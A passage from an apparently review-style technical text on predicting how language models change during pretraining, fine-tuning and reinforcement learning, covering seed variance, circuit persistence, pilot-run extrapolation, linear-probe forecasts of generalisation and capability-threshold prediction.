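Related evidence for language models comes from complete training runs with different random seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. The runs differ in both starting weights and data order, so they show how much chance matters overall, but not how much of the outcome is already settled at a particular checkpoint.

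Overall accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two bad runs at the largest size, but the models agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. If two models would agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer on 62.5 per cent.

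At step 10,000, about 7 per cent of the way through training, a model's answers agreed with those of its final version with a kappa of roughly 0.5, about the same as the agreement between finished models from different seeds. Forecasting a model's average score is much easier than forecasting which questions it will get right.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five of these seeds. The runs became more alike until about step 256, when they were all predicting tokens mainly by their overall frequency. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved sharply apart as they began to use context, although every run was getting better at prediction. After that, around the time induction heads form, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while those of the smallest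 ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the runs differed more after training than before it, when they gave every token nearly the same probability.

At step 256, behavioural tests would find little difference between runs that are about to diverge. The cause of the divergence might already be in the weights, or it might come from later training data. Fehlauer and colleagues compared only complete runs, but the test devised by Frankle and colleagues could help separate these explanations if someone copied one checkpoint from step 256 and trained the copies on data in different orders.

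The two bad runs in *PolyPythias* made it possible to test whether failure can be predicted from the weights. Van der Wal and colleagues computed simple statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a model that sorts the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the bad runs entered one state too early and later fell back to an earlier one. The bad runs began to deviate long before their accuracy declined.

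The number of checkpoints a run spent in each state explained 99 per cent of the variation in final accuracy among the ten largest models. States fitted on the models with 31 to 160 million weights did almost as well when applied to the largest. But most of that variation came from the two bad runs. At sizes without bad runs, the counts explained between 3 and 75 per cent of the variation. With only ten runs and four independent counts, counts unrelated to accuracy would explain about 44 per cent on average.

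A forecast also has to use counts taken before the run ends. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction. By then, the model's current accuracy would probably be at least as good a guide.

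## Which components will carry a skill after fine-tuning

A language model already has circuits for many tasks before fine-tuning begins, so forecasting may be easier than during pretraining. If fine-tuning reuses these circuits, someone who has mapped them can predict which components will carry a skill afterwards.

Some developers already look for the components responsible for a task, then train only those and freeze the rest, hoping to protect the model's other abilities. This approach makes sense only if the components that matter before fine-tuning also matter after it.

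### Circuits that survive fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) studies how the language model Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with a phrase such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

The circuit has 72 attention heads in four groups. One group seems to gather information about the prompt's layout. Another finds the position of the right object in the list, a third passes this position to the last token, and the fourth uses the position to fetch the object.

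Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | chatbot conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

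The original circuit of 72 heads recovered 88 to 97 per cent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. But when the researchers searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones. When they copied the output of the object-fetching heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned model.

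A forecast based on Llama-7B's circuit would have been right about the algorithm but missed more than half of the heads. It probably wouldn't have led anyone to expect that training on arithmetic would improve box tracking either. Prakash and colleagues point out that they studied only one task.

Old abilities can survive even when fine-tuning seems to have removed them. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. Networks that had little training in counting b before fine-tuning seem to have done this. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition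 to an existing ability a wrapper. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, and a linear probe could still read that count from the network's activity.

They found something similar in models that write children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. Two of the fine-tuned models then used twists in 12 per cent of their stories, the same as a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the two models used them in 56 and 44 per cent of their stories, compared with 31 per cent for the control. A probe could still detect the "twist" feature inside the fine-tuned models.

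This supports the forecast that if a probe still finds an ability that a model no longer shows, a little further training may bring it back. Behavioural tests alone would not have revealed the difference between the control and the two fine-tuned models, but a pilot run of 30 steps would have.

The wrappers were clearest when the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. At a tenth of that average, fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation, and the probe for the old count became less accurate.

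### Circuits that change

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) objects that earlier studies mostly chose tasks the model could already do. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic it did badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, accuracy rose from 18 to about 79 per cent. At each checkpoint, they defined the circuit as the 5 per cent of connections with the highest estimated importance. They counted the connections and components that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, as a share of those in the original circuit. This share was two to three times as high for connections as for components. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

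Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained each model on a target task together with general science questions, which were meant to preserve its other abilities. Their main measure, circuit distance, needs no cut-off:

circuit distance = sum, over all connections, of |importance after − importance before|

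In most cases, the attention components changed much more than the feed-forward ones (the blocks of neurons that follow each attention layer). On arithmetic in Mistral-7B, attention components changed by 1.67 and feed-forward components by 0.67, in the paper's units of distance.

Circuits changed even on examples the model had already mastered. Chen and colleagues selected examples from three tasks that Mistral-7B already answered correctly. On these, the attention distance was still 0.80 to 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks the model did badly. Attention components generally changed more than feed-forward components, but in the task of choosing between "he" and "she", the feed-forward components changed slightly more. The model's behaviour also changed slightly, with accuracy on the selected examples falling by 3 to 7 percentage points.

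Chen and colleagues also tested whether the present circuit is a good guide to which components to train. They compared training only the 800 components in the circuit with training 800 random ones, and found no substantial advantage for the circuit. When they varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, accuracy on arithmetic was between 71 and 76 per cent for both methods.

They got better results by fine-tuning the whole model first, finding the circuit in the result, and then starting again and training only those components. Wang and colleagues had done something similar with LoRA, giving more trainable weights to the five layers whose connections had changed most in an earlier fine-tuning run. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this raised accuracy to 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when they picked the five layers at random. Both methods need a finished fine-tuning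 run, so neither is a forecast, but the results show that a good forecast of the later circuit would be useful.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to a forecast. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, they chose the layers by combining the circuits for each step, without finding a circuit for the two-step task. Accuracy was 65.5 per cent, compared with 62.3 per cent for random layers and 67.2 per cent for layers chosen using the task's own circuit.

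Other researchers have reported success with training only selected components, which is puzzling if the present circuit is such a poor guide. Chen and colleagues suggest that those successes mostly involved editing or removing facts, which depend more on the slow-changing feed-forward components. Their own evidence for this is weak. Selecting components by circuit rather than at random raised the forgetting score only from 71.6 to 73.6 per cent when they made a model forget biological knowledge, and from 95.2 to 95.5 per cent when they removed the induction skill.

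### Do these studies really disagree?

The choice of task explains part of the difference. Llama-7B was already right about boxes two-thirds of the time, while Pythia did badly at arithmetic. Chen and colleagues found that circuits moved more for tasks the model hadn't mastered. The training data also differed. Prakash and colleagues measured a skill that the fine-tuning data did not teach directly, whereas the other two teams measured the task they were training. Fine-tuning probably changes a circuit less if the model rarely uses it on the new data.

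But prior ability can't be the whole explanation. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a more drastic kind of retraining, in which ordinary language models learn to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. They compared the 1,000 most important connections before and after retraining, using only problems that both versions of a model solved. On Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, only about 16 of Qwen2.5-7B's top 1,000 connections were still in the top 1,000 after retraining. The average depth of the important components moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8. The retrained model therefore used largely different connections to solve problems it could already solve.

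The choice of measure matters at least as much. Kong and colleagues measure overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number of distinct connections across both. For the John and Mary task from the previous section, the overlap in Qwen was only 0.193, or about 324 shared connections out of 1,000 in each circuit. Yet removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28 per cent, while removing the same number of unshared ones left it at about 92 per cent. A model can therefore depend heavily on the shared connections even when the overlap is low.

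The same measure would give at most 72/175, or 0.41, for the heads in the box-tracking circuits. The old heads alone recovered nearly 90 per cent of the accuracy, even though 0.41 sounds like a large change. Both results can be correct for the same model, because Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old circuit still works, while the others measured how much the list of important connections has changed.

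Cut-offs can also make growth look like replacement. If a circuit always consists of the top 5 per cent of connections, each new connection pushes out an old one, even if the old one matters as much as before. Counting connections instead of components also makes the change look larger, because a component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one important connection. Kong and colleagues found that their overlap values varied with the number of connections they kept, though the shift towards earlier layers on Countdown did not depend on that number.

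Circuit distance avoids cut-offs, but it would be large if every connection became twice as important, even though the circuit was the same. Some of the distance may also be noise. When Chen and colleagues found the arithmetic circuit twice, using two random fifths of the data, the two rankings of attention connections had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.66 for feed-forward connections. Attention connections may therefore seem to change more partly because they are harder to measure. The distance also depends on the method used to find the circuit. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", three methods gave distances of 3.27, 3.69 and 4.66.

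So the findings conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. A circuit found before ordinary fine-tuning will often still work afterwards, especially if the new data don't target its task. But it is much less useful for predicting which other components will join it.

### The charge that interpretability looks backwards

Chen, Zhu and Wang, who also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue in *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) that the problem is more fundamental, because mechanistic interpretability can only dissect abilities that already exist in the weights. A model that can't do a task has no working circuit for it, so searching for one before training can't show where the skill will form. Developers who freeze everything outside the circuit they find may freeze the parts the model needs to learn the skill.

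Circuit-finding methods return a circuit even when the model is bad at the task, so it is easy to miss that the model lacks the skill. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for addition and subtraction in Pythia before fine-tuning, and it reproduced 78 per cent of the model's performance. But Pythia got more than half of these sums wrong, so the circuit was partly an explanation of its mistakes.

The argument is convincing about circuits but not about everything one can learn from the weights. Neither network A nor network B from the first section had an existing ability that could be dissected, but their weights still determined that only B could learn. To use this information, one has to examine both what the weights do now and how they will respond to the new data.

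### Extrapolating from a pilot run

Chen, Zhu and Wang try to estimate how important each component will be after fine-tuning, without carrying out the full run. They start from a standard estimate of present importance. One runs the model on a prompt and on an altered version of it, then calculates:

importance = (activity on one prompt − activity on the other) × gradient of the output score with respect to the activity

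The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Do a pilot run on 1 per cent of the training data, for one pass, at 1 per cent of the usual learning rate. This changes the weights very slightly, by an amount Δ.
2. Calculate how a component's importance responds to small changes in the weights. For a small enough step, new importance ≈ present importance + slope · Δ, where the slope is the gradient of the importance with respect to the weights. This is a first-order expansion.
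3. Assume that full fine-tuning moves the weights K times as far in the same direction. Calculate the slope again at these projected weights and use the average of the two slopes:

later importance ≈ present importance + ½ × (slope now + slope at projected weights) · KΔ

Suppose component X's importance is the square of one weight, now 0.1, and component Y's importance is the square of another, now 0.2. The pilot run raises X's weight to 0.11 and leaves Y's unchanged. Y is more important than X both before the pilot run (0.04 versus 0.01) and after it (0.04 versus 0.0121).

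With K = 50, X's projected weight is 0.1 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.6. Importance is the square of the weight, so its slope is twice the weight, which is 0.2 at the current weight and 1.2 at the projected one, with an average of 0.7. Multiplying that average by the 0.5 change in weight gives 0.35, and adding the current importance of 0.01 gives 0.36. The forecast now puts X far ahead of Y.

This formula is exact for a square, so the forecast is correct if the weight reaches 0.6. If the weight levels off at 0.15, X's importance will be only 0.0225 and Y will still be ahead. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that training continues in the pilot's direction. Fixed-kernel approximations also project training forward from the initial gradients. The new method lets the slope change but keeps the direction of the weights fixed.

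Nobody knows the right K in advance, so Chen, Zhu and Wang average the results for ten random values within a range. The best range was about 10 to 80 for tasks the model could hardly do and 0 to 10 for tasks it already did well, which makes sense because unfamiliar tasks require larger changes. However, they chose these ranges in hindsight, by comparing their estimates with fully fine-tuned models. One could now fix the ranges in advance for a new task.

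### Does the extrapolation help?

They tested the forecasts in Mistral-7B by using them to decide what to train. In one version they trained only the top 20 per cent of individual weights, which they call neuron-level selection. In the other, they used LoRA and gave more trainable weights to components with higher forecast importance. The table shows accuracy after training:

| Basis for selection | Arithmetic, neuron level | Arithmetic, component level | Language, neuron level | Language, component level |
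|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Random | 43.8% | 76.4% | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Present weights | 55.8% | 83.5% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Pilot model | 87.2% | 99.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Extrapolation | 98.8% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 97.6% |

On arithmetic, selecting neurons by the forecast worked much better than selecting them by the present weights, but the pilot model alone provided 31 of the 43 points of improvement. At component level, extrapolation added only 0.4 points to the pilot's result. On the language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, every selection method gave nearly the same accuracy, and at component level random selection did slightly better than using the present weights or the pilot. Extrapolation seems to help most on difficult tasks, since its advantage grew when the arithmetic problems had longer numbers or more steps.

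In the first row of the table, training all the weights scored 15.7 per cent on arithmetic questions with seven possible answers. Guessing would score about 14 per cent, so that training run evidently failed. Some of the other differences at neuron level may therefore reflect how well each selection avoided the same failure, rather than how well it located the future skill. The paper's language scores for its own method are also exactly ten points lower in another table, 86.3 instead of 96.3 at neuron level, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

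Good accuracy is only indirect evidence for the forecast, because training a chosen set of weights can work well even if ordinary fine-tuning would have used a different set. A more direct test is to compare the forecast with the circuit in a fully fine-tuned model. Chen, Zhu and Wang did this for four tasks, including the John and Mary task and the choice between "he" and "she", on which the fully fine-tuned model scored 100 per cent.

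Extrapolation identified 28 to 36 per cent of the 50 most important components in the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, compared with 18 to 24 per cent for the present weights. At neuron level, the figures were 30 to 34 per cent and 20 to 26 per cent. Extrapolation was consistently better, but it still missed about two thirds of the top 50. Some of these may be impossible to predict, since two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds might also produce different top 50s.

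The pilot model did no better than the present weights in this comparison, with 18 to 22 per cent at both levels, but on arithmetic it was far better for choosing what to train. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks are different. They do suggest that a selection can improve training without matching the later circuit much better.

It is also questionable how much of this is interpretability. Even for the highest-ranked components, the part of the formula that depends on K was at least ten times as large as the present importance. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how the components respond to the pilot's change in the weights, rather than on what they do now. It lists places where the skill may form but, unlike the four-step account of box tracking, doesn't explain what the components there will do.

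All the tasks have single-token answers, such as a name or the letter of an option. Chen, Zhu and Wang say this limits the method, because most fine-tuning teaches models to write long answers, where the important components may differ from one token to the next.

Finally, the forecast needs a pilot run, so it can't be evidence that examining the weights is better than doing one. A fairer comparison would be with a somewhat longer pilot run, followed by an ordinary measurement of importance. At component level, even the tiny pilot reached 99.6 per cent on arithmetic, so extrapolation could hardly do better.

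## How far a newly taught task will generalise

A model can learn every example in a fine-tuning set and still fail on new ones, so knowing which components will carry a new skill is not enough to predict how far the skill will generalise. Two papers from autumn 2026 find that generalisation depends a good deal on how the model represents its knowledge before fine-tuning, and that a linear probe can partly predict it.

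### Old facts under new labels

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took facts that language models already knew and gave the answers random new names. For facts about which continent a place is in, "Europe" became "crab" and "Asia" became "zebra". They fine-tuned each model on some of the places, using sentences about a novel in which every place has an animal as its emblem. The model learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab, but was never told that the emblems follow the continents. They then tested whether it would also choose the crab for Munich, which was not in the training data.

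The experiment covered 70 relations, such as the city where a company has its headquarters, in 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so the relations could differ only in how well the models did on the held-out subjects.

The forecast came from a linear probe fitted before fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze ran the original model on a phrase such as "Paris is located in" and recorded its activity at the end of "Paris". They reduced this activity to 16 numbers, z₁ to z₁₆, which measure it along the 16 directions in which the subjects differ most. For each possible answer, the probe then computes

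score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆z₁₆ + b

with separate values of w and b for each answer. The answer with the highest score is the prediction.

A relation could have as few as 25 training subjects, so a probe could easily fit accidental patterns. Trying every layer and keeping the best one would make this worse. Mehri and Schütze therefore used nested cross-validation:

1. Put the held-out subjects aside completely and divide the fine-tuning subjects into ten parts.
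2. Leave out one part. Split the other nine into five groups, and use these to find the layer where a probe works best on subjects it wasn't fitted to.
3. Fit a probe at that layer on all nine parts and predict the answers for the tenth.
4. Repeat this with each of the ten parts left out in turn.

The relation's linear readability is the accuracy of these predictions, minus what one would get by always guessing the most common answer.

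Within each model, a relation's readability before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on held-out subjects afterwards. Part of this correlation could arise because a relation with few possible answers is easier for both the probe and the model. Mehri and Schütze controlled for the number of answers, the number of training subjects, how often the subjects appear in pretraining text and how well the original model recalled the facts. With all four controls, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. They also tried labels from 13 categories other than animals in one model, where the correlation without these controls stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

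### Why recall is a worse guide

Readability correlated with generalisation at 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for how well the model recalled the facts. Recall correlated with generalisation at 0.63 to 0.74, but this fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for readability.

A likely reason is that a model can recall two facts without representing what they have in common. It might link Paris and Munich to "Europe" by separate routes that meet only at the output. Fine-tuning on Paris would then have little effect on the answer for Munich. If the activity for both cities instead contains the same "European" direction, connecting that direction to "crab" is enough to change the answer for both. This would resemble how the lazy networks discussed earlier learn, by reweighting features they already have, although Mehri and Schütze did not measure how much the features changed during fine-tuning.

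The models' mistakes fit this explanation. If a fine-tuned model chooses the zebra for Munich, one can translate that back into "Asia" and check whether the probe also ranked Asia highly for Munich. Mehri and Schütze did this for 37,571 errors, splitting the credit when several explanations matched. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5 per cent of the errors, compared with 8.8 per cent when they shuffled the wrong answers between subjects. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent after shuffling. The probe therefore carries some information about individual subjects, but it doesn't explain most of the errors.

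It is debatable how much this forecast depends on interpretability. Renaming the answers doesn't change which subjects belong together, so a probe that separates "Europe" from "Asia" also separates "crabs" from "zebras". The forecast amounts to a small pilot run that trains a linear classifier on top of the frozen model and tests it on held-out subjects. The paper does not compare it with the obvious alternative of fine-tuning the whole model on some of the training subjects and testing it on the rest. Still, the classifier is so simple that its success must be due mostly to the model's representation.

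### Same loss, different generalisation

The 70 relations differ in many ways besides readability, so the correlation can't show that the representation causes the generalisation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) kept the task the same and varied only the random seed used in pretraining.

Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The training text never gave the cities' coordinates, so the models could learn the map only from such statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning questions, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The test questions mixed the two groups, so a model needed a single map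 that covered both.

The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5 per cent band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30, the level Yang and Park call good. Most of the others had learned the unmixed questions well, so their scores on those were of little use for predicting that they would do poorly on the mixed ones.

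The pretraining seed affected accuracy much more than the fine-tuning seed did. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed explained 74 per cent of the variance. Different seeds changed the overall score here, whereas in the PolyPythias runs they had mostly changed which questions a model got right.

Yang and Park combined the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders and found that neither the starting weights nor the data order alone predicted the result. Later checkpoints predicted it much better. The researchers also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached a certain loss, which for some was only about a third of the way through pretraining. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the finished models.

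### Copying what a good model has learned

To test whether the representation was the cause, Yang and Park first gave the model the correct one. They added each city's true coordinates, converted into a pattern of activity, wherever the city appeared in pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The improvement came from the correct positions, not just from a distinct marker for each city.

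They then tried to copy the representation that a good model had learned by itself. They continued the pretraining of two poor models with an extra penalty:

penalty = squared distance between the poor model's activity and the good model's activity at layer 5

They kept this penalty on during fine-tuning, and the two models reached 0.28 and 0.27. For comparison, they trained the same two models to imitate the good model's next-token predictions. The most likely next token now matched the good model's in 83 to 84 per cent of cases instead of 81, but accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at 0.07. This is a larger version of networks A and B from the first section, which had similar outputs but developed differently with further training. It also fits with subliminal learning, a later topic, in which a model's outputs pass on its traits only to models built from the same base.

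Copying worked only partly, since 0.28 is far below 0.90 and below the good model's own score of at least 0.40. Starting fine-tuning with the copied representation also wasn't enough. When Yang and Park dropped the penalty during fine-tuning, one model reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Fine-tuning can evidently destroy a useful representation, so a forecast has to account for the training method as well as the starting model.

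Part of this result also holds for language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned Pythia models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then tested the models on the country of people whose city the models had learned but whose country had never been stated. The worst of ten models with 160 million weights scored 22.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.3 per cent when made to copy a good model's representation from layer 10 of 12. Holding the model close to its own old representation gave only 25.6 per cent.

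They repeated this with 410-million-weight models, copying from layers 20 and 22 of 24. In 22 of 24 settings, every run with copying beat every run held to its own representation. Copying from early layers added nothing at either size. However, these experiments repeat only the copying and do not test whether anyone could have examined the ten Pythia models in advance and predicted which would generalise best.

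### The hit rate of the probe

Yang and Park tried such a forecast for the 278 small models. Without fine-tuning the pretrained models, they gave each one 2,500 questions from the new task and fitted a linear probe to read the correct angle from its activity at the equals sign, just before the answer. They fitted the probe only on unmixed questions.

Suppose a developer can fine-tune only 27 of the 278 models, about a tenth. Fifteen of the 278 are good, so a random choice of 27 would include about 1.5 good models on average. The 27 models with the highest probe scores included 7, so choosing by probe score raised the chance of getting a good model from about 5 per cent to 26 per cent. However, 20 of the 27 selected models were not good, and the selection missed 8 of the 15 good ones.

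Choosing the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss would have found 2 good ones. The probe found 7, which looks much better, but Yang and Park point out that with so few good models the difference is not statistically clear.

The measures that best fit the single-map explanation were even worse at predicting generalisation. One was whether a coordinate readout fitted to one group of cities also worked for the other. This and similar measures of the map's shape had correlations of at most 0.16 with generalisation. The interventions show that the representation matters, but Yang and Park don't know which of its properties matters.

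A pilot run is again a strong alternative. Ranking the models by their accuracy after the first 4 per cent of fine-tuning gave roughly the right order, without a probe or mixed questions.

### Forecasts from pilot runs

A developer deciding whether to pay for a fine-tuning run may only want to know the final score. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long et al., 2026) predicts it from 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and how improbable the text is under the base model. The other ten come from a 100-step pilot run and include how quickly and steadily the loss falls, how large the gradients are and how far the weights move. Decision trees fitted to earlier runs turn these numbers into a predicted score. Some of the numbers are measured inside the model, but the method doesn't require knowing what any part of the model does.

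They carried out more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested the forecasts on 370 they had left out. The target was the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1 per cent of forecasts were within 3 points. The scores varied so much that always predicting the average would have given an error of about 17 points. Other methods had larger errors:

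| Basis of the forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Dataset and pilot run together | 1.47 |
| Scores of smaller models | 2.11 |
| Pilot run only | 3.38 |
| Dataset only | 3.50 |
| Extending the pilot's loss curve | 7.43 |

These figures are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Luo and colleagues made their datasets by sampling, slicing and adding noise to public collections, then split the runs at random, so many test datasets probably closely resembled datasets used for fitting. The method also needs a new set of runs for each base model. The error was 5.02 points with 400 runs on Llama-3-8B, and 3.75 points with 450 runs on the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B.

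Fine-tuning can also help to predict what a larger model will do without fine-tuning. Below a certain level of pretraining, a model may do no better than chance on a task when it gets only a few worked examples in its prompt. The first section briefly mentioned a method for predicting when this will change. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, describe accuracy with the formula

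accuracy = A × max(E − pretraining loss, 0) + B

Accuracy stays at its floor B until the pretraining loss falls below E, and then rises at rate A. Fine-tuning on the task raises E, so weaker models can already do it, and more fine-tuning data raise E further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data D and fitted

E = k × (log D)^α + C

They then extended the curve down to the few examples in a prompt. Suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.1 with 6,000 fine-tuning examples, at 2.0 with 600 and at 1.9 with 60. If the pattern continues, it would appear at 1.8 with six examples in a prompt.

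Using only checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights, they predicted the threshold to within 0.1 nats on all four benchmarks they tried, which they checked with models of 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU and school mathematics problems, they could predict successfully from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. On the other two benchmarks, they needed models trained with about half. They also predicted that the LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion weights, but they could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion.

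Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning shifts the threshold, but the forecast works without knowing the reason. Fine-tuning might speed up a change already under way inside the model, or it might just bring out an ability the model already had.

The four kinds of forecast answer different questions, so their accuracy can't be compared directly:

| Forecast | Question it answers | What it needs |
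|---|---|---|
| Mehri and Schütze | Which new tasks will this model extend to unseen cases? | A probe fitted to the training examples |
| Yang and Park | Which of many similar models will generalise best on this task? | A probe fitted to the new task for each model |
| Luo and colleagues | What will this fine-tuning run score on a benchmark? | A 100-step pilot and hundreds of earlier runs |
| Snell and colleagues | When will further pretraining make an ability appear without fine-tuning? | Many fine-tuning runs on weaker models |

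### Facts that a model can recall but not use

Mehri and Schütze tested new subjects with the same kind of question as in training. Models have more trouble using a new fact in a different kind of question, even when they have clearly stored it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught models biomedical and academic facts that were mostly new to them. For example, a model might learn that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets that gene. After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97 to 100 per cent of the facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 per cent of questions that combined two of them, such as which drug targets a gene expressed in embryos.

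Dai and colleagues suspected that the models stored the facts in layers where the rest of the computation couldn't use them. To test this, they copied the model's activity for the first item in the question, such as "embryo", from one layer to another. When they used the best pair of layers for each question, accuracy rose to between 2.2 and 6.2 times its previous level. In Qwen2.5-3B, it rose from 11 to 54 per cent.

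This is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best pair of layers by checking which one gave the right answer. With 36 layers there are 1,296 pairs to try, and some may work by luck. Copying activity from an unrelated question raised accuracy to only 18 per cent, but that control always copied into the same layer, so it had 36 chances per question.

Such hidden knowledge might be an early sign that a model will learn to combine its facts. Dai and colleagues examined models that had just memorised the facts. Among runs that later answered the combined question reliably, copying between some pair of layers already produced the right answer in 73 per cent of Llama runs and 63 per cent of Qwen runs. Without copying, the models could answer correctly in only 12 per cent of the Llama runs and 5 per cent of the Qwen runs.

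However, the same sign also appeared in runs that never succeeded, and Dai and colleagues don't report how often. Suppose 30 per cent of runs eventually succeed and 70 per cent of those show the sign early. If 20 per cent of the failing runs also show it, a run with the sign has a 60 per cent chance of success. If 70 per cent of the failing runs show it, the chance is 30 per cent, the same as for any run, so the sign doesn't help predict success.

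The diagnosis was more useful for changing the outcome. Dai and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning that pulled the activity for the first item at a middle layer towards its activity at a later one. They chose the layers in a small pilot on Qwen2.5-3B, then used the same relative depths in three other models. Accuracy on questions that required combining facts improved in all four models. In Qwen2.5-3B it rose from 9.6 to only 18.7 per cent, although the model could still recall about 98 per cent of the facts.

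## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model's reasoning

The forecasts in the previous section took the training data as given. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data by attempting problems, so what it learns depends on what it can already do. The method suits mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. The model receives no worked solutions, only a reward for each attempt: 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

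Many experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

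A forecast therefore has to predict both the model's attempts and its response to them, and chance can greatly affect the outcome. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with a billion weights and started reinforcement learning from its early checkpoints. From the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, two runs with different random seeds had almost the same training reward, but one improved a great deal on school mathematics and the other hardly improved. Both runs began with identical weights, so examining the checkpoint could not have shown which one would improve. This sensitivity to the seed had disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

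### Pass@k and rare successes

To measure what a model can already do, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

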